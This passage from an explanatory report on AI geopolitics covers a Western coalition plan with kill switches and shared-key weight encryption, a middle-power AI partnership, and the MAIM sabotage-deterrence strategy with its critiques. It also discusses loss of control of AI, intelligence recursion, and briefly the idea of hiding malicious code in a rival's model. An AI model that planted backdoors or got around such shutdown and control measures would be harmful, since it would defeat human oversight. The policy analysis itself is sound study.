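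Profits would be divided just as unevenly. If the eight smaller founders split their 15 per cent equally, each would receive about $1.9 billion. If 190 countries were in good standing and the world population were 8 billion, a country of 50 million people would get about $58 million from the reserved shares, a little over a dollar per person. China would get about $0.9 billion unless it bought more equity.

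### Holding the strongest member to its word

Voting rules would not stop a government that had decided to seize the project, so Forethought added physical safeguards. Half the computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that at least six of the nine founders would have to act together to unlock them. A footnote in *An international project to develop AGI*, Forethought's newsletter edition of the proposal, suggests using Shamir's Secret Sharing. This method divides a key into pieces so that any six restore it and any five reveal nothing about it.

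Both safeguards have gaps. The project has to decrypt a model to run it, so whoever controls the building might be able to copy the decrypted version. And if each founder could use the kill switch alone, New Zealand would have a veto over a project of which it owned perhaps 2 per cent. Forethought believed the United States might refuse this and offered a milder arrangement, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. That would leave the American half of the chips intact after a seizure.

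Forethought argues that Washington would accept such a plan because it needs allies. They could share the cost, supply researchers and put the project first in line for chips. They could also threaten to withhold the machines that chipmakers need, or to sell them to China. The plan requires little of the United States in return, which makes it more feasible than MAGIC but also limits how far the allies could restrain Washington. According to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called at the G7 summit in June 2026 for a US-led coalition to protect against AI's risks, a much smaller step than joint ownership.

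### China outside the coalition

Bargaining is much easier among nine friendly governments than in a global body, because the founders largely trust one another and a formula settles most of the dispute over shares. But the coalition openly plans to build superintelligence and leaves out the state most able to compete with it.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) warns that China might respond to such a project by merging its own AI projects, trying harder to steal model weights or blockading Taiwan. Pausing at the crucial moment would also be harder if politicians had justified the Western project as a way to beat China. But pooling computing capacity might lengthen the Western lead and allow more time to be careful. The paper describes the overall effect as very unclear, but its guess is that centralising would be harmful, mainly because it would concentrate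 so much power.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) replies that the promised benefits and reassurances would give outsiders less reason to steal weights, cut corners on safety or attack data centres. This could work for most countries, since they could not train a model above 10^27 FLOP anyway and would receive money and technology for not trying.

China would be giving up a real frontier programme for restricted access and less than 1 per cent of the profits. It could buy more equity, but the founders could vote to refuse it membership. The promise about sovereignty matters more, and China would have to trust the coalition to keep it once the coalition had the power to break it. In the earlier example, attacking was worth 4 to the declining state. A permanent 40 per cent share of everything in dispute would have been worth the same, enough to keep the peace if the rising state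 could have guaranteed it. Forethought's plan contains no such guarantee for outsiders, because only founders hold the kill switches and the pieces of the key. Giving China one of each would make the promise more believable, but Forethought was reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power. An excluded rival might therefore still consider sabotage.

Forethought has become more hesitant about an international project. It now thinks it more likely that AI's self-improvement will be fairly modest and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. If so, a monopoly would have most of the same dangers but less benefit.

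### Middle powers without a monopoly

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) wrote *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* for "AI bridge powers", countries with substantial talent and computing capacity but too little to reach the frontier alone. They feared that these countries would have to either depend on American or Chinese systems or use less AI and fall behind. They proposed a partnership that would build its own frontier models and guarantee its members access, without requiring anyone else to stop building theirs.

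Events in June 2026 made dependence look riskier. Anthropic gave European organisations, including the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Claude Mythos 5, a model that can find flaws in critical software. Ten days later the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, *Access is Not Safety*, 2026). Access returned on 1 July, after the government lifted the order.

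The case for pooling rests on how the costs of AI behave. Training a model costs the same however many people later use it, while the cost of running it grows with the number of users. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* compares training to writing a book and use to printing copies. Partners can therefore share the expensive part and run the finished model separately. Abecassis and colleagues projected these hardware and training costs:

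| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5bn | $1.1bn | $2.8bn | $6.6bn |
| Leading computing cluster | $3bn | $5.7bn | $10.8bn | $20.6bn |

Ten countries could split the cost of the 2028 training run at $660 million each. But a frontier developer also pays for experiments, failed attempts and sometimes several large runs a year. The projections extrapolate from past growth rates and may also be too low. According to the Blueprint's own notes, Anthropic's chief executive expected training runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026.

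Compute is the harder constraint. In the Blueprint's data for October 2025, the six G7 countries other than the United States had about 79,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. If the six had devoted every chip to one training run, they could have reached 10^27 FLOP in about five months at full speed, or perhaps a year in practice. They could have built one very large model this way, but they would have had no chips left for the research needed to stay competitive.

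Abecassis and colleagues expected five European "gigafactories" to add more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. That date now looks very optimistic, because the European Commission only opened the tender on 30 July 2026, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The tender includes up to €10 billion of public money and a target of at least €20 billion in private investment. By comparison, five American companies expected to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure.

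Distributed training, in which separate data centres work on the same model and exchange updates, has made it more practical to pool chips in different countries. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) examined this approach as a route to European frontier AI in *Pooling Europe's compute*. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey cautioned that nobody had demonstrated the newest techniques at the scale of the largest models, and that pooling does not increase the number of chips. They put Europe's working AI compute at about a tenth of America's.

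Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who left for California decades ago, and citation counts favour researchers whose best-known work is older. The figure is evidence that many leading researchers have ties to bridge powers, but it doesn't measure how many would move back.

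Abecassis and colleagues did not expect the partnership to match American spending. They pointed to DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which came fairly close to the frontier for less money, and proposed that the partnership concentrate on reliability and new methods. These examples are good evidence that it could build a useful model somewhat behind the leaders, but weaker evidence that it could keep up. Brookings was more sceptical and advised middle powers to focus on industrial AI and critical infrastructure, partly because they can already get Chinese models close to the frontier very cheaply. The Blueprint anticipates this objection, arguing that governments may stop companies from releasing such models once they become dangerous enough.

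### What exclusivity buys and what it costs

The main benefit of exclusivity is that a project without close rivals can stop for several months to examine a worrying result. For bridge powers already behind the frontier, the same pause would be a serious setback, and it would not slow anyone else.

The earlier example of five racing companies, each with a 10 per cent risk of losing control, shows how the two models differ. If all five are Western and a Chinese project with the same risk joins the race, the chance of at least one failure rises from 41 to 47 per cent. Adding a bridge-power laboratory with the same risk would raise it to 52 per cent, while adding a perfectly safe one would leave it at 47. Merging the five Western companies into one project with the same 10 per cent risk would cut it to 19 per cent, provided the merger did not intensify the race with China. If the merger pushed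 the risk of each of the two remaining projects above about 27 per cent, the chance of at least one failure would exceed 47 per cent.

A bridge-power laboratory could reduce the danger indirectly, by showing that safer methods work, attracting researchers away from less careful companies and giving its members more influence in negotiations. These effects are plausible but hard to measure. The more certain benefits to its members would be guaranteed access and some control over how their models behave. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledged that a partnership would not automatically put safety first.

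An exclusive project gains time, but it needs a ban, inspectors to enforce it and penalties for outsiders, and it concentrates enormous power in one place. The Blueprint avoids all of these, and it gives China much less reason to attack pre-emptively because it offers nobody a monopoly. It could also begin without American consent, though probably not against determined American opposition, since most of its chips would come from US companies. Brookings described an undated draft letter from the State Department, which Reuters reported in August 2026. The letter would tell the 35 signatories of a US statement on AI that no country can combine Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain initiative, with "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with Washington's expectations. Japan, South Korea and the EU have all joined Pax Silica.

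The two designs could also be stages of one strategy. Forethought listed a separate "Airbus for AGI" among the threats that allies could use to bring the United States into a joint project. Given current compute figures, that threat would put less pressure on the United States than the Netherlands' ability to withhold chipmaking machines that no other country can supply.

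## MAIM: deterring a bid for AI dominance by threatening sabotage

Under the coalition plans, an excluded rival might still attack a superintelligence project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed using this threat as a deterrent. They argued that if every great power expects its rivals to disable its project before it succeeds, none has much reason to begin one. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. In its simplest form, it needs no treaty or new institution. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the AI data company Scale AI when the paper appeared in March 2025.

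### The argument step by step

Suppose one state is close to building superintelligence. If it keeps control of the system, it can use it to dominate a rival, and if it loses control, the rival is in danger along with everyone else. The rival therefore has a reason to stop the project, however hard it believes AI is to control. In the race game, a government that put the risk of losing control at 10 per cent went ahead with its own dash, but it would still want to stop anyone else's.

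In Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja's *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), a Lawfare podcast interview, Hendrycks described how superintelligence might let one state dominate another. It might design effective missile defences or help a state find submarines and mobile launchers, and either would weaken a rival's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. He did not think every dangerous capability would provoke sabotage. AI with expert knowledge of virology, for example, would mainly help terrorists, so the superpowers would share an interest in keeping it from them.

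Domination also requires a large lead, and American and Chinese developers have been fairly close. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected one to come from an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. In the interview, Hendrycks imagined a company with about 200 researchers suddenly gaining 100,000 AI researchers, each working at 100 times human speed. That is nominally equivalent to 10 million people. The real gain would be much smaller, since the AI researchers would compete for the same chips to run their experiments, but it could still be enough to leave a rival far behind.

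Some analysts doubt that a lead in AI would bring dominance so directly. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that a state with AGI would still have to convert it into wealth and military power, and might fail. A government that accepted this would have less reason to risk a confrontation. The argument is weaker for superintelligence, which could do much of the conversion itself.

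Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, pointed out that frontier AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage. They need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in huge data centres that are difficult to hide or protect, they rely on a fragile supply chain for chips, and most AI companies have weak security. A state could try to bury its data centres, but that would add years and enormous costs, and it would still have to worry about spies, disloyal staff and threats against its other assets. Money and time spent on protection would also slow the research, so a state that tried to make its project safe from attack might fall behind.

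States therefore have a strong motive and the means to disrupt a rival's project, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang concluded that they would do so. A government that understands this will expect to lose its investment and will not make a bid for dominance.

The race game gives a rough idea of how reliable the sabotage has to be. A dash for superintelligence was worth 1 + 4q a year, where q was its chance of success, and restraint was worth 3. If rivals disable the project with probability m before it succeeds, the dash is worth only 1 + 4q(1 − m). Even if the project would otherwise be certain to succeed, the dash is worth less than restraint when m is above one half. If q is 0.75, m only has to be above one third.

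But restraint is worth 3 only when both sides hold back. A state that holds back while its rival races gets 0, so it would do better to dash at almost any odds. The saboteur must therefore hold back too. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* similarly argues that if China sabotaged American projects while still racing, the United States would probably escalate, whereas an offer to slow down together would make a settlement more likely.

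### A forecast and a recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that MAIM is already the default, because states will disrupt a threatening project whether or not anyone designs a system around it. It also argues that governments should preserve this situation and make it more stable. Readers have often confused the description with the recommendation.

The word "default" suggests that the standoff already existed in 2025. Hendrycks was more careful in the interview with Frazier and colleagues, saying that he was describing where the world might be later and that he did not think China was paying attention to the idea yet. The descriptive claim is therefore best read as a forecast of what great powers will do once their leaders take superintelligence seriously.

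Delaney broke this forecast into three conditions. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. He gave a 60 per cent chance that China would then act strongly enough to delay American development by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Although he judged each step more likely than not, the chance of all three is only about 25 per cent. These figures are one researcher's judgements.

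By August 2026 the idea had reached the mainstream of American defence policy. A CNAS report recommended that American officials hold an exercise to rehearse blocking a Chinese AGI project and work out when and how they might intervene. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quoted the report's suggestion that cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". This partly supports the forecast, though a government that still needs an exercise to decide when it would act cannot yet make a very credible threat. The report is also evidence only of American thinking, and because American companies lead in AI, the forecast depends more on what Chinese officials would do.

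A government could accept the forecast of sabotage and still reject the recommendation. It could strengthen its data centres and promise severe retaliation, which Delaney listed as sensible policies for people who would rather see the United States race ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, by contrast, wanted states to prepare the means of sabotage, declare when they would use them and leave their own projects exposed, though they did not advocate attacking anyone's data centres now. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper* described the strategy as "a call to action" and urged policymakers to carry it out.

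### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder is a series of increasingly severe responses. The lowest rung of MAIM is espionage, which lets a state learn what its rival is building and how close the rival is to finishing. The next is covert sabotage, which sets the project back without revealing who was responsible, or even that anyone was. Overt cyberattacks to disrupt the project come third, followed by physical attacks on data centres. The top rung is wider hostilities, in which a state threatens things unrelated to AI.

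Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hoped that states would never need the most severe measures, and thought physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They recommended better cyber capabilities partly to give leaders an alternative to missiles.

The lower rungs are less likely to start a war, but a rival is also less likely to recognize them as a warning. If engineers blame a failed training run on an ordinary fault, they will try again. Hendrycks and Khoja argued that the risk of sabotage can deter even when the victim cannot tell who is responsible. This is plausible if the victim at least suspects sabotage. They also expected early, limited attacks to warn a rival that it had crossed a line, but this works only if the rival notices the attack and understands its purpose.

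### Measures to keep the standoff stable

In such a standoff, a government might attack an ordinary data centre by mistake, or misread a limited cyberattack as the start of a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed several measures to reduce these risks.

The simplest measure is to declare the escalation ladder in advance. Each side would explain what it regards as threatening and how it would respond, so that its rival would recognise a limited response. The main red line is an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja did not think states had to define it precisely, since American threats to answer devastating cyberattacks seem to work without an exact threshold, and continuing talks could make the line clearer. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which rivals must both know where a red line is and be able to monitor it. A recursion may be hard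 to monitor because satellites can detect a large data centre but cannot show whether people or AI systems are directing the research inside it.

Another measure is to build data centres in remote places. Cold War nuclear planners developed the idea of "city avoidance", which meant aiming at military bases instead of population centres. If a data centre shares a city's electricity supply, an attack on the project may cut power to homes and hospitals, and the victim will have far more reason to retaliate. Building a data centre abroad brings the host country into the dispute. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm their rivals.

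The measure most at odds with ordinary security advice is to avoid hardening, or protecting projects so well that rivals can neither see nor disrupt them. Hendrycks compared this measure to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let one another fly over their territory because mutual inspection made surprise less likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which supports deterrence over racing, argues that if frontier projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only missiles would be left to threaten them, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

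*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that security must still be strong enough to stop non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for rival governments to watch and disrupt one another's projects. This range may be narrow. A government whose spies can see how far a project has advanced may also be able to steal its model, which would give that government less need to sabotage the project and more reason to race. American companies also have commercial reasons to protect their work from China and would probably resist a policy of leaving it exposed.

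Chip security would keep large numbers of advanced chips away from rogue states and extremist groups. Deterrence depends on the people running a project caring about the consequences and having something to lose. It works badly against a group that would accept destruction or that its enemies cannot find. Stopping chip smuggling therefore helps limit the contest to governments that can deter one another.

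Inspections would give states a better basis for decisions than espionage. A government that cannot tell a superintelligence project from a consumer chatbot service may attack the wrong facility. Human inspectors could tell them apart, but might leave with trade secrets or military information. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggested that an AI system could instead examine the code and activity on site and report only whether the facility was keeping to its declared limits, an idea they called speculative. Both sides would have to trust that neither had tampered with the system, which would be difficult if one of them had built it.

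A joint off-switch would give rivals an agreed way to stop a project without attacking it. Forethought's coalition would give such switches to its own leaders, but under MAIM, rivals would have to share them. Sharing them would make the threat of sabotage far more reliable and much less violent. It would also expose every participant to blackmail or malicious shutdowns, so governments would want strict limits on which chips the switch could disable and when anyone could use it.

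### Objections to a moratorium and a monopoly

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang presented MAIM as an alternative to three strategies. They dismissed a hands-off approach, with no government restrictions on AI developers, because it would do little to keep dangerous models from terrorists and rival states.

They rejected a voluntary moratorium because they thought states would not keep to it. Many of its supporters hoped that states would stop once tests revealed a dangerous capability, such as advanced hacking, but armed forces want some of those same capabilities. Without a reliable way to check for secret projects, each side would suspect the other and carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja later argued that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt only if they could detect and stop violations.

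This objection is strong against a moratorium that relies on promises, but weaker against one with inspections and penalties. MAIM's own stabilising measures include inspections, and Hendrycks and Khoja described deterrence as a path towards enforceable agreements. The remaining disagreement is partly about which step comes first. Supporters of a treaty want governments to agree on limits and then build the means to enforce them, while Hendrycks and Khoja thought governments would have little reason to accept verification until each could threaten the other's project.

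Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang were most concerned about one monopoly strategy, an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. Its supporters hoped that the United States could build a decisive lead and then dictate terms. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that the competition with China had become too close to assume such a lead. He also doubted that a modern Manhattan Project could stay secret, since the data centre would be visible to satellites and people would notice several hundred leading researchers disappearing. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that such a project would typically lead to extreme escalation, and that the worst foreseeable outcome would be everyone's death.

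The same reasoning applies to Forethought's coalition, which would leave China outside. It applies less strongly to MAGIC, because China would be a member with people inside the laboratory. MAGIC would face sabotage threats mainly from states that refused to join, or from members that believed another government was about to seize it.

### Retaliation and prevention

Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he used the name MAIM largely as an allusion to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would survive long enough to destroy it in return. Both arrangements depend on shared vulnerability, but they work quite differently.

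| | Nuclear MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What it deters | A nuclear attack | A bid to build superintelligence first |
| What the other side threatens | Retaliation after the attack | Sabotage before the project succeeds |
| What each side must protect | Enough weapons to retaliate | Its ability to watch and disrupt the rival |
| What must stay vulnerable | Cities and society | Frontier AI projects |
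| Whether it requires knowing who attacked | Yes | No |
| How long it must last | Indefinitely | Some years, until states can build a more verifiable arrangement |

Hendrycks and Khoja used these differences to answer critics who judged MAIM by the standards of MAD. They compared it instead to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. This precedent is closer in that the attacker acts against a capability that does not yet exist. But it is less reassuring because the United States is far stronger than Iran, whereas MAIM would have to work between great powers that can hurt each other badly.

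Sabotage also depends more on timing than nuclear retaliation does. A submarine crew can retaliate after the missiles have landed, so a country does not need to predict exactly when an attack will come. A government that delays sabotage until a rival has superintelligence has probably waited too long, but one that acts early may attack a harmless project. Hendrycks and Khoja thought there would be enough time, since most projections put months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. If there were less time, a government would have to rely more on suspicion when deciding whether to act.

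A saboteur must be able to repeat the attack, because the victim can repair the damage and try again, perhaps with better protection. Under MAD, by contrast, the threat works only if nobody has to carry it out. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists the viability of repeated sabotage as an open question.

### Nonproliferation and competitiveness

Deterrence was one of three aims in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The second was nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, governments would track advanced chips, developers would guard their model weights, and technical safeguards would prevent people from using AI to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Rivals could cooperate on nonproliferation more easily than on superintelligence, because neither wants terrorists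 to have such tools.

The third aim was competitiveness. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted the United States to adopt AI in its armed forces, make more chips at home, write clear laws for AI agents and soften the effects of automation on workers. They expected companies and countries to keep competing, and Hendrycks hoped to channel that competition into fields such as robotics, drones and chip manufacturing, where a lead would be less likely to threaten a rival's survival.

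This aim can conflict with deterrence. American chip factories would make the United States less vulnerable to an invasion of Taiwan, but they would also make it harder for rivals to disrupt an American AI project through its supply chain. A state that gathers more chips and adopts AI throughout its armed forces may also seem to be preparing a bid for dominance, even if it isn't.

### What sabotage can enforce and what it leaves undecided

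MAIM mainly addresses the problem of enforcement without a central authority. A state that believes a rival's project threatens its survival does not need a treaty to make it act. If the threat works, it also eases the commitment problem Fearon described, because a declining state has less reason to fight a preventive war when it can stop the shift in power by less damaging means.

In its minimal form, MAIM adds coercion between states to the 2023 lists, but those lists already included much of what would make it stable. Inspections and agreed limits belong to the enforcement model, and a joint off-switch would need rules about who may use it. Hendrycks and Khoja accepted that the more stable forms include verification and enforcement, although the minimal ones require no new treaty. Making MAIM safer makes it more like an arms control agreement, with sabotage as an unusually direct penalty.

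MAIM does not settle how to distribute the benefits of advanced AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* ends with the possibility that states might eventually allow a recursion under human supervision, after negotiating how to share the gains. In the interview, Hendrycks said benefit-sharing might make such a project acceptable, but placed it "much later on". The negotiation could be difficult because every state able to sabotage the project could in effect veto it, and could demand a larger share for leaving it alone.

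Most countries could not make such a demand, because they have no means of disabling a frontier project. They would benefit if the great powers deterred one another, but would have little influence if those powers agreed to proceed. American allies might be equally worried about the United States losing control of an AI system, but a country that relies on American protection could hardly threaten to sabotage American data centres.

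A nuclear power with a weak AI programme is in a more dangerous position. Hendrycks and Khoja thought that Russia, for example, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

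## Whether the threat of sabotage would deter or provoke

Most critics of MAIM accept that a government might attack a rival's project to keep it from reaching superintelligence first, but they doubt that threatening such attacks in advance would make anyone safer. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, made this case in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* soon after the proposal appeared. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney listed seven features that made nuclear deterrence reliable, such as a clear red line and clear warning of an attack. They judged four missing from MAIM and the other three uncertain. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares the proposal with a checklist for successful deterrence. MIRI would prefer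 a regime that stops states from developing advanced AI at all. Hendrycks and Khoja replied to all of these critics in September 2025.

### What a state gains by backing down

Rehman and colleagues argued that even a believable threat of sabotage might not deter a state, because it would lose about as much by halting its project as by letting a rival wreck it. The state might as well continue and hope that the attack fails.

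The earlier race game shows when this argument holds. In that game, sabotage that worked more than half the time could deter even a dash that was otherwise certain to succeed, but only because mutual restraint was worth 3 a year and a failed dash was worth 1. If a state that halts instead gets nothing in return, halting is also worth 1, and dashing is the better choice unless sabotage always works.

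The RAND objection is therefore very strong against a demand that one side stop, but much weaker against an offer that both stop. MIRI saw promise in combining threats with incentives, including credible assurances that the benefits of AI would be shared.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied that threats would be useful even against a state determined to race. If rivals tied their threats to an intelligence recursion, the state would have a reason to choose less dangerous methods. It would also have to spend money protecting its project, leaving less for research. And if it ignored every warning and refused to negotiate, its rivals would know it was hostile and could justify stronger measures. These effects are plausible, but they would slow a race rather than prevent one, and the last would mainly help other governments decide to escalate.

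Hendrycks and Khoja also doubted that any state would persist regardless of the consequences once it expected such a response. MIRI was less sure. It thought leaders might avoid a project they expected to lose, but might also gamble if they thought the alternative was permanent subjugation.

### Stopping a project or only delaying it

Deterrence by denial means convincing an opponent that an action will fail, while deterrence by punishment means threatening consequences so severe that the action would not be worth it even if it succeeded. MAIM relies mainly on denial, but MIRI argued that sabotage is probably not effective enough for denial to work.

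Developers watch training runs closely, so they would probably notice tampering and could restore the last good copy of the model. Destroying hardware is also difficult. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. AI chips are spread across many facilities with different equipment and operators, and engineers could stop an attack from spreading by cutting power. Mazarr added in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

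MIRI's essay also draws on tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis. The American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both down. But in the exercises observed, even unrestricted espionage, cyberattacks and missile strikes never halted development. The essay acknowledges that this is a small sample, and the results depend partly on what the organisers assumed about sabotage.

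Hendrycks and Khoja based their reply on how exposed projects were in 2025, and added that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Delaney described two further methods. A saboteur could hide malicious code in a model, or merely claim to have done so, and the model's owner might then be afraid to use it for military purposes. This would take few resources and be fairly believable. A few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could damage electronics across the United States and set AI back by years, but such an attack would be very hard to tell apart from the start of a nuclear war.

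Delaying a rival might be enough in a close race. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025, so a six-month delay would have erased the American lead. But a saboteur can catch up only by continuing its own programme, and the victim would then have the most reason to retaliate.

If sabotage cannot make a rival's AI project almost certain to fail, a government might also have to threaten punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. MIRI considered this far more dangerous, because each side would be threatening to start the wider conflict that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

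### Whether a government would carry out the threat

Wildeford and Delaney's main objection was that a victim can deter sabotage too. The first Trump administration declared in its 2018 nuclear posture review that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might decide they would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. The United States could encourage that conclusion by promising massive retaliation, protecting its data centres and concealing how far its projects had advanced. Wildeford and Delaney called this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm agreement on red lines.

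Hendrycks and Khoja cited this kind of threat to show that vague red lines can deter, since nobody has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack. But if a vague threat of nuclear retaliation protects the grid, it might also protect American data centres, making a rival less likely to sabotage an American AI project.

Governments also regard training AI as a normal activity and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answered that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that a state which disrupts it is defending itself. They expected norms to change as officials came to understand the stakes, and argued that nuclear deterrence would also have sounded absurd in 1930.

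Iran's bombing of Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, is some evidence that states already treat data centres as military targets. But striking a commercial site in a third country during a conflict is much less risky than attacking the territory of a nuclear power in peacetime. The self-defence argument also has a weakness, because a government building superintelligence could sincerely describe its own project as protection against a rival. Both sides might then believe that the other had attacked first.

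### Intelligence recursion as a red line

A government that made an intelligence recursion its red line would have to distinguish AI-assisted research from research that AI does alone, even though its rival's laboratories would be moving gradually from one to the other.

By November 2026 that transition was under way. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated that AI was already speeding up research at one leading laboratory. Its forecasters all thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

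Suppose AI does a share f of a laboratory's work almost instantly, while people do the rest at their usual pace. Research then proceeds 1/(1 − f) times as fast. It goes twice as fast when AI does half the work, 10 times as fast at 90 per cent and 100 times as fast at 99 per cent. Real gains would be much smaller, because experiments also need chips and time, but a laboratory could still pull far ahead of its rivals before its research became fully autonomous. A government could also keep the research from counting as fully autonomous by telling a few employees to approve each new design.

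A state could also advance in steps so small that none justifies a response, which Wildeford and Delaney, like MIRI, called "salami slicing". MIRI also argued that the line comes too late. Once AI can do research alone, the state that controls it may be so close to a decisive advantage that its rivals have no time to detect the change and act. An earlier line around dangerous capabilities would be difficult to draw, because developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do and often improve it after training. A model that is better at ordinary programming is probably also better at AI research.

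Hendrycks and Khoja expected a recursion to leave rivals enough time to respond, and thought inspections could support an earlier red line if it did not. They agreed that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work, but compared imprecise red lines to laws, which often use terms such as "reasonable" and still influence what people do. The comparison is only partly convincing, because courts decide what counts as reasonable and most people accept their rulings. Under MAIM, each government would judge its rival's conduct itself, probably more harshly than its own.

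Governments therefore have reason to fear recursion, but it makes a poor tripwire now that laboratories are approaching it gradually. States could replace it with something measurable, such as the share of a laboratory's chips that AI systems use for experiments without human direction. Inspectors would need access to the laboratory's records to check the share.

MIRI preferred red lines at a much earlier stage, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Rivals could monitor these more easily and would have more time to respond. They would also have to give up some harmless and useful AI, a trade-off that MIRI accepted. Threatening sabotage to enforce such limits would have much the same effect as a treaty that caps compute, but without the other side's consent.

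### Why a larger catastrophe need not slow a race

MAIM's supporters expect fear of catastrophe to make states cautious, as it did with nuclear weapons. Tan (2026) argued in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that this fear can fail to affect the decision to race.

In the nuclear case, a state is considering a first strike. The strike costs I. With probability π it destroys the enemy's arsenal and brings a prize worth V, and otherwise the enemy retaliates and causes damage D. If the state waits, the peace continues, which counts as 0. Striking is therefore worthwhile only if πV − (1 − π)D − I is above 0, so the prize has to exceed

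V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

The threshold rises with D. If I is 10 and D is 100, the prize must exceed 120 when π is 0.5. If the enemy can almost certainly retaliate, so that π is only 0.1, the prize must exceed 1,000.

In the AGI race, π is the chance that the first system deployed is safe. The state that deploys it pays I and wins V if it is safe, but both states suffer D if it is not. Deploying first is therefore worth πV − (1 − π)D − I. A state that waits while its rival deploys wins nothing and faces the same risk of catastrophe, so waiting is worth −(1 − π)D. Because the expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both cases, going first is better whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is.

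| Minimum prize for acting first, with I = 10 | D = 100 | D = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear strike, π = 0.5 | 120 | 220 |
| Nuclear strike, π = 0.1 | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| AGI race, π = 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| AGI race, π = 0.1 | 100 | 100 |

Tan called the range of prizes between the two thresholds the "suicide region". If V is 60, π is 0.5 and D is 100, deploying first is worth 30 − 50 − 10 = −30, and coming second is worth −50. Each state expects to lose by deploying, but deploys anyway because it expects to lose more if its rival goes first.

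The result depends heavily on the assumption that somebody will deploy. If both states waited, each would get 0, which is better than −30. In this example, a state should wait if it thinks the chance that its rival will deploy is below 60 per cent, since its average loss from waiting is then less than 30. Tan assumed that the race was already under way and that each side took the other's acceleration for granted. Tan contrasted this with a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which covers the stage before a race, when states can still choose to cooperate. In that model, cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. A shared danger can thus keep a race from starting, but is much less effective at stopping one in which both sides are sure that the other will continue.

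The danger can even speed up a race, because if a state believes that its own safety methods are better than its rival's, deploying first seems to protect everyone. With I at 10 and D at 100, a state that gives its own system a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's 40 per cent would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. A larger D would make it more eager still. For the same reason, Tan doubted that a limited AI disaster would slow the race unless it led governments to change the rewards and penalties.

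### Adding sabotage to the model

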